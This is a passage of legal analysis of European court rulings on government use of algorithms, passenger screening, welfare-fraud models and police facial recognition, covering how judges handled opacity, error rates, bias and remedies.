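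Without this ruling, the eight criteria would have protected few of the people whom bulk interception is designed to find. The same reasoning should cover a foreigner whose data a government analyses with software on its own territory. It is less clear whether it would apply if the government collected and analysed the data on servers abroad, because the chamber relied heavily on where the surveillance took place.

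### The stages of an AI system

Suppose an interior ministry collects public social media posts and uses a language model to look for people who may be planning political violence. The model scores each account, and officers read posts from the highest-scoring accounts and write reports. The ministry stores the reports, sends some to the border police, and retrains the model on the officers' decisions.

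These steps match the four stages of bulk interception fairly well. An independent body would have to approve the project before it began, knowing its purpose, the sources of the posts and what the model was meant to detect. The ministry would need a separate check before singling out a named person, and would have to keep records of what the model flagged and what officers did next. Rules on deletion and sharing would have to cover the scores too. Someone who suspected that the model had flagged her could complain to a body with access to those records, even if she lived abroad.

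The comparison becomes difficult with selectors. A supervisor can read a list of email addresses and ask why each is there, but a language model has no such list. The category "threats of political violence" describes what the ministry wants to find, but the model might also give high scores to sarcasm, song lyrics or angry posts in a minority dialect. The independent body would need test results showing which kinds of posts and people the model flags, and how often it is wrong. Neither the eight criteria nor the six older safeguards expressly require such tests, though an applicant could argue that the fourth criterion covers them.

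In bulk interception, the judges treated automated filtering as less intrusive than the later stage, when an analyst reads the messages. That ranking may not hold for language models, which can infer someone's politics or mental health during the filtering, before any officer opens a post. Access Now, a digital rights group that intervened in the British case, had warned that machine learning made large collections of data more invasive, but the judges did not discuss this in their assessment. Their wording could still cover inferences by a language model, because they required the strongest safeguards when an agency analyses information about a particular person, as well as when an analyst reads the content.

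If the border police stopped people based on the score alone, no officer would have read the posts, whereas GCHQ's system could not issue an intelligence report on a message that no analyst had viewed. The ministry would have removed the chance for a person to notice that the alarming post was a song lyric, so the case for testing the model before launch would be much stronger.

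## The first judgments on government algorithms, 2017–2026

EU border authorities already use a system similar to the interior ministry's to screen air passengers. Software checks everyone's booking details before a flight and picks out people for officers to look at. The Luxembourg Court has ruled on this kind of screening twice. National courts in the Netherlands, Britain and Germany have ruled on software that looks for benefit fraud, the faces of wanted people and links between police files. The judges in these cases did not inspect the software, and they had to decide whether its use respected people's privacy without knowing exactly how it worked. Sometimes a government or supplier kept that secret, and sometimes nobody could have explained it.

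### Screening air passengers

Passenger name records are the details an airline holds about a booking, including names, travel dates, itineraries, baggage, and contact and payment details (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022, *Ligue des droits humains*). A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a government unit in each member state. The unit's software compares them with police databases and can check them against "predetermined criteria", patterns that the authorities associate with terrorism or serious crime. A hypothetical example is a passenger who pays cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure and checks in no luggage.

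The Luxembourg Court first considered such software in Opinion 1/15 (July 2017). The European Parliament had asked it whether a draft agreement to send passenger records to Canada was compatible with the EU Charter, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Without examining Canada's criteria, the judges reasoned that any software working from unverified booking data must make mistakes, which the European Commission and the French government conceded at the hearing. To judge how large the margin of error was, they relied on the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, whose opinion on the draft suggested that it was significant.

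They then set conditions for software they had not seen. The criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, so that they picked out people who might reasonably be suspected. An officer had to re-examine every match by non-automated means before the authorities acted against a passenger. The two sides also had to review periodically whether the criteria were still reliable. The draft agreement failed this and several other tests, and the EU could not conclude it as it stood.

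In *Big Brother Watch*, the Strasbourg Court relaxed the requirement of reasonable suspicion for bulk interception, but the Luxembourg judges kept a version of it for the results of the search. Software may search the records of people whom nobody suspects, but the people it identifies must be ones an officer could justify suspecting.

*La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020) extended these conditions from airlines to telecoms companies. A French law let the government make these companies run algorithms over all their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The judges regarded this as a particularly serious interference with the Charter rights to privacy and data protection, because the companies were in effect screening the whole population for the state. They allowed it only on much the same terms as storing everyone's such data, including a serious threat to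 national security, a time limit and independent review. They also repeated the conditions from Opinion 1/15 and added that the authorities must publish general information about the analysis and notify anyone they single out for closer examination, once doing so no longer endangers their work.

### Five wrong matches out of six

In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union tested a passenger screening system against the Charter for the second time (Irion, 2022, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*). A Belgian human rights league had challenged the national law that implemented the 2016 directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether the directive itself was valid. EU judges try to read EU laws in a way that keeps them valid when the wording allows. The Court upheld the directive, but read it so narrowly that governments lost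 many of the powers they thought it gave them. For example, a country that faces no real terrorist threat may not collect the records of flights within the EU, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

This time the judges had some evidence of how well the software worked. They cited a 2020 European Commission document on matches that officers had checked by hand. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software flagged were false positives.

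When the software flags a traveller, the chance that the match is right is therefore at most one in six. A match that survives the officer's check shows only that the case seemed worth passing on, not that the traveller committed an offence.

The same software looks far more accurate if its errors are measured as a share of all passengers. The Commission reported that in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and that the units passed 0.11% on to the police or other authorities. Out of a million passengers, that makes 5,900 flagged, 1,100 passed on and 4,800 dropped. The software therefore wrongly flagged only about one passenger in 200, even though about 81% of its matches (slightly less than the court's figure) were wrong. Both numbers are correct, but a government defending the system will prefer to quote the one in 200.

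The errors probably affect some travellers more than others. Software that confuses a traveller with a wanted person of a similar name may do so every time she travels. The published figures also combine database matches with matches against the predetermined criteria, so they do not measure how accurately the criteria alone predict.

The judges accepted that so many false positives limited the system's usefulness. But they did not consider it unsuitable, because it had already found some passengers who posed a risk and officers had to review every match. The system's lawfulness therefore depended on that review.

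### Why the judges ruled out self-learning systems

Machine learning risked making the review meaningless. If the reviewing officer cannot see why a program flagged a passenger, she has nothing to check and can only clear the passenger on a hunch or accept the program's result.

The judges began with the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". They held that this rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that they took this reading from their Advocate General. Apart from the wording, they reasoned that AI might be too opaque for anyone to tell why the software had flagged a particular passenger, which would deprive her of her right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the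 Charter.

The judges' demands for ordinary software show what they thought a remedy required. The authorities must enable a passenger to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, but they do not have to reveal the criteria at that point. If she sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and she must be able to do the same unless this would threaten state security.

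The reach of the ban is less clear. A government unit could train a model on past cases, freeze it, have officials approve it and use it unchanged until the next version. The judges' wording does not obviously cover this model, because it does not modify anything without human review. But a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. A passenger relying on the reason for the ban would have a better argument than a government relying on its wording, because a court cannot examine criteria that nobody can state. The judges did not settle the point, however, and their ruling concerns only passenger records.

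### A secret model in The Hague

The Dutch government used a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. The law allowed it to combine seventeen categories of personal data held by different public bodies, including records of work, debts, housing and benefits. A risk model searched the combined files, in which pseudonyms replaced people's names. Government analysts then examined the hits, and the people they considered suspicious became the subject of a risk report. The authorities used SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, generally poor ones. Nobody had to tell residents that the model had processed their data or that a report about them existed.

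Several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued, with support from the UN's expert on extreme poverty. They alleged that SyRI used deep learning to build profiles of people. The state denied this but refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators because fraudsters might adapt their behaviour. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not tell who was right about the nature of the system because the state had given it nothing to check.

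The judges decided the case under Article 8 of the Convention. They accepted that fighting fraud met a pressing social need, a concession that OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* described as somewhat disappointing. They also reminded the government of its special responsibility when it introduces new technology, an idea from *S. and Marper*. But they held that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance.

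The judges used EU data protection law to assess the balance. They took into account the principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation, and called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (translated in Bouter, 2020). Purpose limitation means collecting data for a stated purpose and not reusing them for an incompatible one, and data minimisation means using no more data than that purpose requires. The claimants had also relied directly on the EU Charter and on several articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to the headnote to Dommering's (2020) case annotation. The judges instead applied the EU principles within their analysis of Article 8, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

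This borrowing was easier than most because the GDPR already bound the Netherlands. The government could not complain, as Turkey had in *Demir and Baykara*, that judges were imposing rules it had never accepted. A court outside the EU could not treat the GDPR as binding, but it could find much of the same content in Convention 108.

The judges said that a model applied only in problem neighbourhoods might link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, they could not judge whether the state had dealt with this risk, and they did not find that SyRI discriminated against anyone. The Hague court held the lack of evidence against the state, whereas the Strasbourg judges in *Klass* had given the German authorities the benefit of the doubt.

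The government's worry about fraudsters was a reason not to publish the indicators, since some people would avoid a certain combination of income and address if they knew it triggered an investigation. But that worry did not explain why no judge or independent expert could see the indicators.

### Explanations and trade secrets

The Luxembourg Court dealt with that distinction in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the assessment, would not explain it properly, citing trade secrets. The GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a Vienna court asked what that meant.

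The judges said the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. It cannot satisfy this duty by handing over an algorithm or a description of every step in the calculation, because neither would help an ordinary person contest the decision. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

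That suggestion is useful for opaque systems. Suppose a firm tells CK that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. A court-appointed expert can test this by entering her data again with the longer period, without understanding anything else about the model. The explanation gives her a specific claim to dispute, though it does not show whether using someone's address history is fair.

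If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges held that a member state may not exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake, as Austrian law did. The Dutch government could have protected its fraud indicators through a similar procedure.

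The ruling concerned a private company, but the GDPR also binds most public bodies, except when police and similar authorities process data to fight crime. It would therefore help someone refused a benefit more than a passenger flagged as a terrorist. The right to an explanation also applies only to automated decisions, and a welfare office may say that its staff make the decisions. An earlier Luxembourg ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), limits that defence, because under it producing a score counts as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily.

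### Judging what a statute permits

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned differently in its judgment of 16 February 2023. Under a state statute, Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir to search and link data held in separate police files. Hamburg had passed a similar statute but had not yet used it. The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say over the use of their personal data. The court had derived this right from the German constitution in 1983.

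The judges first held that linking files the police already have is a separate interference with this right, because it can produce new knowledge about someone. A name in a burglary report, a number plate and a witness statement may reveal much more together than they do in separate files. The seriousness of the interference depends on the kinds and amount of data and on what the software is allowed to do with them.

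The judges examined what the two statutes permitted, without trying to find out what the software actually did. Since the statutes set hardly any limits on data or methods, the judges assessed them as if the police might use everything the words allowed. Such a broad power would be constitutional only if the police had sufficiently concrete signs of a danger to something as important as life or liberty, and neither statute required that. The judges declared the Hamburg provision void immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

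The court allowed police to use self-learning systems, but only with special procedural safeguards that compensate for the difficulty of tracing their results. It wrote that such systems could interfere especially seriously with people's rights because they may drift away from what humans programmed and become harder to follow, and it cited the Luxembourg ruling on passengers for this point. It added that the state could lose control over these systems, and that software from private companies or foreign states carries a risk of hidden manipulation. A legislature can therefore choose between a narrow tool with a lower threshold for use and a powerful one that police may use only in serious situations.

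This approach suits a court that cannot inspect software, since the judges only have to read the statute. It also lets the court stop a system before it harms anyone, as in Hamburg. But a legislature can satisfy the court by drafting a narrow, precise statute, which may still authorise software that is usually wrong.

### Facial recognition in Britain: from Bridges to Thompson

British courts have had two major cases on police facial recognition. The contrast between them shows how much depends on what claimants choose to argue. In the first, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police cameras had scanned his face on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. The software converts each face into a set of numbers, compares it with a watchlist and alerts officers if the similarity score passes a chosen threshold. It did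 not match Bridges to anyone on the watchlist either time.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three grounds. One was that the interference was not in accordance with the law under Article 8, because the force's policies left officers too much discretion about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. But the judges called the immediate deletion of unmatched faces crucial. They also considered the effect on someone in Bridges's position negligible, and did not think that scanning many other people made it weightier.

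A second failure concerned the data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that the police must carry out before they use personal data in a way likely to threaten people's rights. British legislation implementing an EU directive imposed this duty. In its assessment, the force overlooked the problems with watchlists and locations and so did not deal with them.

The finding on bias is the most useful for AI. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. Experts disagreed about whether the software misidentified some groups more often, and the manufacturer would not reveal its training data. Without deciding whether the software was biased, the judges held that the force had breached its own duty by never checking, and that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy could not excuse this failure.

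The safeguard that the judges in that case valued most, the immediate deletion of unmatched faces, also prevented the police from measuring bias in live use. To do that, the police would have needed to know the race and sex of everyone who had walked past. A test on volunteers or stored footage avoids this problem, though it may not reproduce the lighting and crowds of a real street.

The next major ruling came more than five years later, which a barristers' blog post carried by Inner Temple Library's *AI and Policing* (2026) called a "mind-bendingly long time" in AI. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, whom the police were seeking for allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, the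 director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

The force rewrote its policy in September 2024, after the claim began, and paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that the new version removed broad watchlist categories, such as associates of people already on the list. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the remaining challenge to the new policy in April 2026.

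The policy allows facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in operations to protect events or critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or increase in crime rate, is in the top quarter for the police district. The force divides London into fixed hexagons with sides of 200 metres and scores each for the number, harm and frequency of crimes. An officer must apply in writing for a deployment, and a senior officer must decide whether it is proportionate.

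The claimants argued that this still let the police put cameras almost anywhere. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that the hotspot rules covered 85% of the force's territory, which he revised to 62% after the police criticised his method. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit his reports, finding that they covered only one of several restrictions that apply together. The question was whether the policy let officers act arbitrarily, which a broad policy does not necessarily do.

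This answer follows from the British case law, which separates a power's clarity from its proportionality. A rule allowing cameras in 85% of London is clear, and whether it is excessive is a question of proportionality. The claimants had not raised that question, perhaps because the Court of Appeal had already called the effect on unmatched passers-by negligible. They also did not bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

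The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened, asked the court to reconsider how intrusive the technology was given recent advances in AI. Holgate and Farbey saw no evidence of a significant change since *Bridges*. They also declined to consider permanent cameras such as those recently installed in Croydon, because that would be speculation.

The judgment gives unusually good figures on errors. In a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, the software falsely matched about one face in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. A longer list contains more possible lookalikes. In live use from January to early September 2024, the force recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. In July 2024 it raised the similarity score that triggers an alert from 0.6 to 0.64, in two steps. Between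 January and early October 2025 it had twelve false alerts. Big Brother Watch says the force scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. If the pace was steady, that is one false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces.

Someone flagged by these cameras in 2024 was therefore very likely to be the person on the list, whereas a passenger flagged by screening was very likely to have been flagged wrongly. Part of the reason is that whether two photographs show the same man has a correct answer, which officers can usually find within minutes, while a prediction that a passenger may be a terrorist can't be checked that way. The low error rate did not help Thompson, who had several identity documents with him and, according to Big Brother Watch, still spent more than 20 minutes with the police.

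Thompson planned to appeal. By June the force was preparing to use the cameras in the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026).

### When each response to opacity works

Treating secrecy as a defect in the law is the easiest approach for judges, because a state that doesn't explain its system loses the case. It works when the government could describe the system but chooses not to, as with SyRI. It works less well in national security cases, where courts have accepted considerable secrecy since *Klass*. It also depends on people knowing that the system exists. The groups in The Hague could challenge SyRI because the Dutch parliament had put it in a statute, but they would have no such statute to challenge if an agency quietly bought similar software.

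A state can also respond by publishing its rules without changing the software. The Metropolitan Police's policy was public and readable, as the claimants accepted. It did not tell passers-by how the software compares faces, and the judges did not think it had to. That is defensible for facial recognition, since people can understand a mistaken match without knowing the mathematics, but a person whom a model has labelled a likely fraudster needs to know more.

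Requiring an assessment beforehand helps when a supplier keeps its code secret but the police can still test the product by running thousands of photographs through it and counting the mistakes for each group. After *Bridges*, a force that has done no such test will struggle to defend itself under the equality duty. The National Physical Laboratory's study is the kind of evidence the Court of Appeal wanted.

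*Thompson* also exposed a weakness in this approach. A court that asks only whether a test exists may end up accepting the police's summary of it. Neither side referred the judges, Holgate and Farbey, to the text of the laboratory's report. The judges relied instead on a police director's statement, which the claimants did not challenge, that the report had found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. The Luxembourg judges went further in *Hadopi* by requiring regular independent checks.

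Testing is harder for systems that predict behaviour. Welfare investigators mostly look into people the model has flagged, so they learn how often it flags someone wrongly but seldom how many fraudsters it misses. If they have always investigated poor neighbourhoods more than rich ones, their records will also make a biased model look accurate. To test such a model, assessors would also have to investigate a random sample of people it did not flag, which is expensive and intrusive.

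Banning a technology is the strongest response, and it makes most sense where a wrong result can seriously harm someone and nobody can explain that result. A secret hearing does not help if the government does not know the reason either, and a court cannot learn from an average error rate why the software flagged a particular passenger. The best argument against a ban is that the permitted software may be less accurate. If simple criteria and database searches are wrong five times out of six, a self-learning system that was wrong only two times out of six would spare many innocent people a check.

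The strength of that argument depends on what follows a match. If an officer looks at a file for a few minutes and the passenger never notices, fewer mistakes may matter more than better explanations. If the match leads to questioning, a missed flight or an entry in a police database, the passenger needs reasons she can contest, and the Luxembourg judges were right to insist on them. Requiring intelligible reasons for each match might have achieved this while leaving engineers free to find a method that provides them. That rule would also have covered the frozen model, which the judges' wording may allow.

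A ban is also difficult to enforce from outside. A passenger cannot tell whether officials wrote the criteria themselves or copied them from a machine-learning model, and the unit may have good reasons for keeping the criteria confidential. An independent reviewer would have to inspect the records of how the unit developed and changed them.

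## Facial recognition and intelligence algorithms in Strasbourg, 2023–2026

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on police facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), three years after the British Court of Appeal had done so. The case concerned the arrest of a man who had protested alone on the Moscow metro. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* describes it as the Court's first judgment on whether the technology is compatible with human rights. In December 2024 the Court dismissed fourteen applications about a French law that lets intelligence services run algorithms on communications networks, without deciding whether the algorithms were lawful. The French applicants could not point to anything like Glukhin's arrest.

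### One man and a cardboard figure

In August 2019 the Russian authorities charged the activist Konstantin Kotov with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner, which protested that Kotov faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests.

By the next day, an anti-extremism police unit monitoring the internet had found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the pictures identified him, but within two days the police had his name and home address. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. Glukhin said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

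Russian law allows a person to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €283).

Glukhin alleged that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then to locate him on the metro with live cameras, which compare faces as people walk past. Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras by September 2017 and on all of its roughly 175,000 cameras by September 2020.

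### Proof without a record

Glukhin could not prove either use of facial recognition. The police report mentioned only "operational-search activities", and the Russian courts summarily dismissed his objections to those activities. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to tell the person concerned.

The judges inferred from the circumstances that the police had used facial recognition. The police had identified a stranger very quickly, and the government gave no other explanation, although the Court had asked it specifically about facial recognition. As a legal basis for the police's actions, the government had cited a decree requiring metro cameras that could identify "target persons". The judges read this as an implicit admission that the police had used live recognition. They also cited a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project,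 which described the police tracing many protesters this way and leaving the technology out of the case files.

The evidence that police used live facial recognition to find Glukhin was weaker than the evidence that they used facial recognition on the Telegram pictures. The government had told the Court that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted people, and live recognition needs a watchlist. The judges did not discuss this. A government trying to win the case might have produced an officer who had recognised Glukhin, or camera logs with no match for him, but Russia stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022.

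The court's approach to evidence in *Glukhin* helps people who suspect that a state has used AI on them. *Zakharov* already lets applicants challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone watched them. In *Glukhin*, the judges went further and found, without direct proof, that the police had used a particular technology on a particular man. Because there was no record of its use, they required less proof from the applicant. But an applicant must still point to an event that calls for an explanation. If an algorithm marks someone's tax return for inspection, that person sees only an ordinary inspection and has nothing unusual to point to.

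### Why Russia lost

The judges dealt first with freedom of expression. They found a violation of Article 10 because the Russian courts had punished Glukhin merely for failing to give notice, although he had been peaceful and had disrupted nothing.

Under Article 8, the judges considered the quality of Russian law together with the necessity of the measures, as the Grand Chamber had done in *S. and Marper*. They had "strong doubts" about the law. It allowed the authorities to process biometric data, such as measurements of a face, "in connection with the administration of justice", which apparently covered any court case. It did not limit when or why police could use facial recognition, or whom they could look for. The government could not point to any authorisation procedure, supervision or remedy.

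However, Russia lost on necessity, because the judges held unanimously that there had been no pressing social need to use facial recognition on Glukhin. They considered the technology "particularly intrusive" and required a high level of justification for it, with the highest level for live use. Glukhin's data showed him protesting and so revealed his political opinions, and the Court's earlier case law gives such data extra protection. His offence was so minor that Russian law did not class it as a crime. The judges also said that using the technology to find peaceful protesters could discourage other people from protesting. They awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Zakharov, who had challenged the law in general, had received no damages.

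As in *S. and Marper*, the judges ruled on necessity, so a clearer statute would not be enough. But this also meant they did not have to decide which safeguards a facial recognition law must contain. They called for "detailed rules" and "strong safeguards", said the need for safeguards was greater when the cameras are live, and left the details to later cases.

### Guidelines listed but hardly used

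Those details were available in the specialised instruments that the judges had in front of them. The judgment reproduces extracts from five, which run to about seven pages:

- a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on technology and protest
- the Committee of Ministers' 1987 recommendation on police data
- guidelines on facial recognition that the committee of Convention 108 adopted in 2021
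- the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing
- guidelines on police facial recognition that the EU's data protection board had adopted only weeks before the judges met

In their reasoning, the judges referred back to only one of these, the Convention 108 guidelines, which they cited by paragraph number when they described facial recognition as particularly intrusive, especially when live. The guidelines therefore gave some support to the stricter test for live cameras. For the other legal principles, the judges relied on the Court's own judgments, above all *S. and Marper*.

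The unused passages would have mattered more to other applicants than to Glukhin. The Convention 108 guidelines call for laws that set a minimum accuracy for the algorithm in each type of use and allow that accuracy to be audited. The judges included neither requirement in their list of what Russian law lacked. The EU board considers a face scan a serious interference even if the police find no match and delete the data at once. That view would help passers-by such as Ed Bridges, because the British Court of Appeal thought the effect on him was negligible.

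The Convention 108 guidelines and the EU directive also treat biometric data as sensitive whenever the authorities use it to identify someone. The judges gave Glukhin's data heightened protection because it revealed his politics, a narrower reason that a suspected shoplifter identified by the same cameras could not rely on.

This was a reasonable way to decide the case, since Russia had lost on simpler grounds. But it makes *Glukhin* a weaker example of borrowing than *S. and Marper* or *Podchasov*, because the result would almost certainly have been the same if the Court had listed none of the five instruments.

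### A precedent set against an easy opponent

The free expression group ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case and wants a moratorium on all biometric technologies, called the ruling "groundbreaking" in *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement published on the day of the judgment. Joldoshev, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, calls the case an important precedent for AI governance and writes that the Court stressed that less restrictive alternatives existed. But the judges never compared facial recognition with other ways of finding Glukhin. That test appears only in the EU guidelines they quoted.

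The judges wrote that they were deciding only whether the police could justify using facial recognition on Glukhin, not whether it could be justified in general. They accepted that fighting crime, especially organised crime and terrorism, depends heavily on modern methods of identification. They required the highest level of justification for live cameras, which implied that a good enough reason might exist. Accuracy and bias did not come up, because the police had found the right man.

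Russia's defence in *Glukhin* was very weak. The offence was trivial, the law had almost no limits and no approval procedure, and the government did not answer the main factual allegation. The Metropolitan Police's policy, which the High Court upheld in *Thompson*, contains both limits and an approval procedure. If that policy reached Strasbourg, the British government could distinguish *Glukhin* on nearly every point. The applicants could still demand the highest level of justification and argue that a policy covering much of London is not detailed enough. The *Glukhin* judgment contains no guidance on how a court should answer those arguments.

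*Glukhin* is a much stronger precedent about protest. The judges concluded that using such intrusive technology on someone who was exercising freedom of expression was incompatible with the values of a democratic society. After *Glukhin*, a government would struggle to defend using facial recognition to trace people whose only offence was to join a peaceful march that the authorities had not been notified about, however well it had drafted its law. *Glukhin* does not settle what happens if a few marchers attack bystanders and the police scan the whole crowd to find them. The offence would then be serious, and the Court would have to decide how much weight to give to the scanning of everyone else.

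### The French algorithms

The French case began before Glukhin's protest. An intelligence law of July 2015 gave the French services several new powers, including the use of algorithms that the Luxembourg Court examined in *La Quadrature du Net*. *Association Confraternelle de la Judiciaire v France*, a summary by Privacy International, one of the interveners, calls these algorithmic devices "black boxes" and says they work in real time on the networks of phone, internet and web-hosting companies. The law also covered hacking and devices that track mobile phones.

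The applicants in *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France et autres requêtes* (2024), before the European Court of Human Rights, were journalists, lawyers and their professional bodies. The first eight applied on 3 October 2015, the day the intelligence law came into force. French law barred the intelligence services from watching journalists and lawyers because of their work, but the applicants argued that some techniques, such as the algorithms, were not aimed at anyone in particular. The government said that all the techniques were targeted.

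The judges did not settle this disagreement or decide whether the applicants had victim status. They rejected the privacy and free expression complaints because the applicants had not exhausted the remedies available in France. Twelve applicants had used none. The other two, journalists at *Le Monde*, had gone to the French authorities but had not relied on the Convention there.

French law offers two remedies, one after the other. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance, even without proof, can first ask an oversight commission, the CNCTR, to check. Its nine members are four parliamentarians, four senior judges and a specialist in electronic communications. The commission can see the collected data and the records of how the intelligence services used them, but it can only recommend that surveillance stop.

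The complainant can then go to a special panel of the Conseil d'État. Its judges have security clearance and access to all the relevant files, and they can raise legal points that the complainant did not know to raise. They can cancel an authorisation, order data to be destroyed and award compensation. The complainant sees little of the evidence, and the panel reveals whether any surveillance took place only if it finds something illegal. It told the two *Le Monde* journalists that it had made the checks they asked for and that no action was necessary.

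The Strasbourg judges considered this remedy effective in principle. They accepted that the panel gives limited reasons, because states may refuse to confirm or deny surveillance. They quoted the view in *Klass* that a remedy against secret measures need only be as effective as the secrecy allows. They noted that only five of 35 states in a comparative survey let a court review such surveillance afterwards: France, Ireland, Serbia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom.

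Between its creation in 2015 and the end of 2023, the commission received 391 complaints, and none led it to recommend stopping any surveillance. The panel had decided about forty cases and found nothing illegal. Perhaps the services had not watched these people, or had watched them lawfully. But when the commission ran checks on its own initiative, it found irregularities. In 2023 these included surveillance that continued after its authorisation expired, data kept too long, missing records, and two cases in which the services had transcribed material from the professional work of people in protected occupations. Because nobody receives notice of surveillance, the people affected had no particular reason to complain.

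The applicants argued that a Convention complaint to the panel would have been hopeless. The judges answered that the panel had not yet decided any case when the first twelve applied, and that doubts about a new remedy do not excuse people from trying it. This answer fits the *Le Monde* journalists less well, because they applied in April 2017, after the panel had held in cases about intelligence files that its procedure respected the Convention. The Court rejected the twelve applications unanimously but the journalists' two only by a majority.

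### What the French decision means for hidden AI

In states with a remedy like France's, someone who suspects surveillance by a secret algorithm must now complain to the national authorities first, relying on the Convention, and can apply to Strasbourg if she loses. The first group of applicants waited more than nine years to be told that they should have complained in France first. In March 2024 the Conseil d'État held that the rules on communications data, including the provision on algorithms, complied with the Convention, so a future applicant could have a French ruling to challenge in Strasbourg.

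It makes sense to send people to the national judges first, because those judges can read secret files, which the Strasbourg Court normally cannot, and could ask engineers to demonstrate the software. But the Court did not check whether the French bodies examine the algorithms in such ways. It relied on their access to documents and data, and did not separately consider whether they could tell a well-designed program from one that flags people for bad reasons. An applicant could raise this in a new case, citing the Court's earlier ruling on expertise in the security files case.

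The panel's short answers are also a problem because national courts normally establish the facts before a case reaches Strasbourg. If the French panel reports only that it has checked and found nothing illegal, the Strasbourg judges will know little more about the algorithm than they did in 2015. They could still review the statute, as they have done since *Klass*, but they could not review what the software does unless the government chose to explain it or they insisted on an explanation.

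The judges in the French case also did not rely on any data protection or AI instrument in their reasoning, because they never reached the question of what Article 8 requires of an algorithm.

### How the judges see it

On 31 January 2025, fifteen days after publishing the French decision, the Court held a seminar on AI for judges from across Europe. Judge Saadet Yüksel said that the Court had "not yet heard a case directly related to artificial intelligence and human rights" (seminar proceedings, European Court of Human Rights, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). At the same event, law professor Lucie Cluzel-Métayer discussed *Glukhin* as an example of the dangers of AI surveillance. Both descriptions are defensible, because facial recognition is a form of AI, but the judges in *Glukhin* decided whom the police could look for and why, and did not have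 to examine how the software worked.

In December 2025, Judge Arnfinn Bårdsen took much the same view as Yüksel in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights*. He wrote that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerns AI as such. He expects the law to develop case by case, with no "grand Master Plan", and thinks the Court should start from its existing judgments on new technologies. He also expects the Court to consider any emerging consensus in national, EU and international law, in line with the common ground doctrine.

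Bårdsen also expects cases to reach the Court only after states have applied their own AI rules, so governments must protect people first. This follows from subsidiarity, but it can leave people unprotected for a long time. Moscow extended live recognition to its whole camera network while Glukhin's case was pending. National courts may sometimes get the Court's view sooner through Protocol 16 to the Convention, which Bårdsen mentions. It lets the highest courts of participating states ask the Court for an advisory opinion while a case is still before them.

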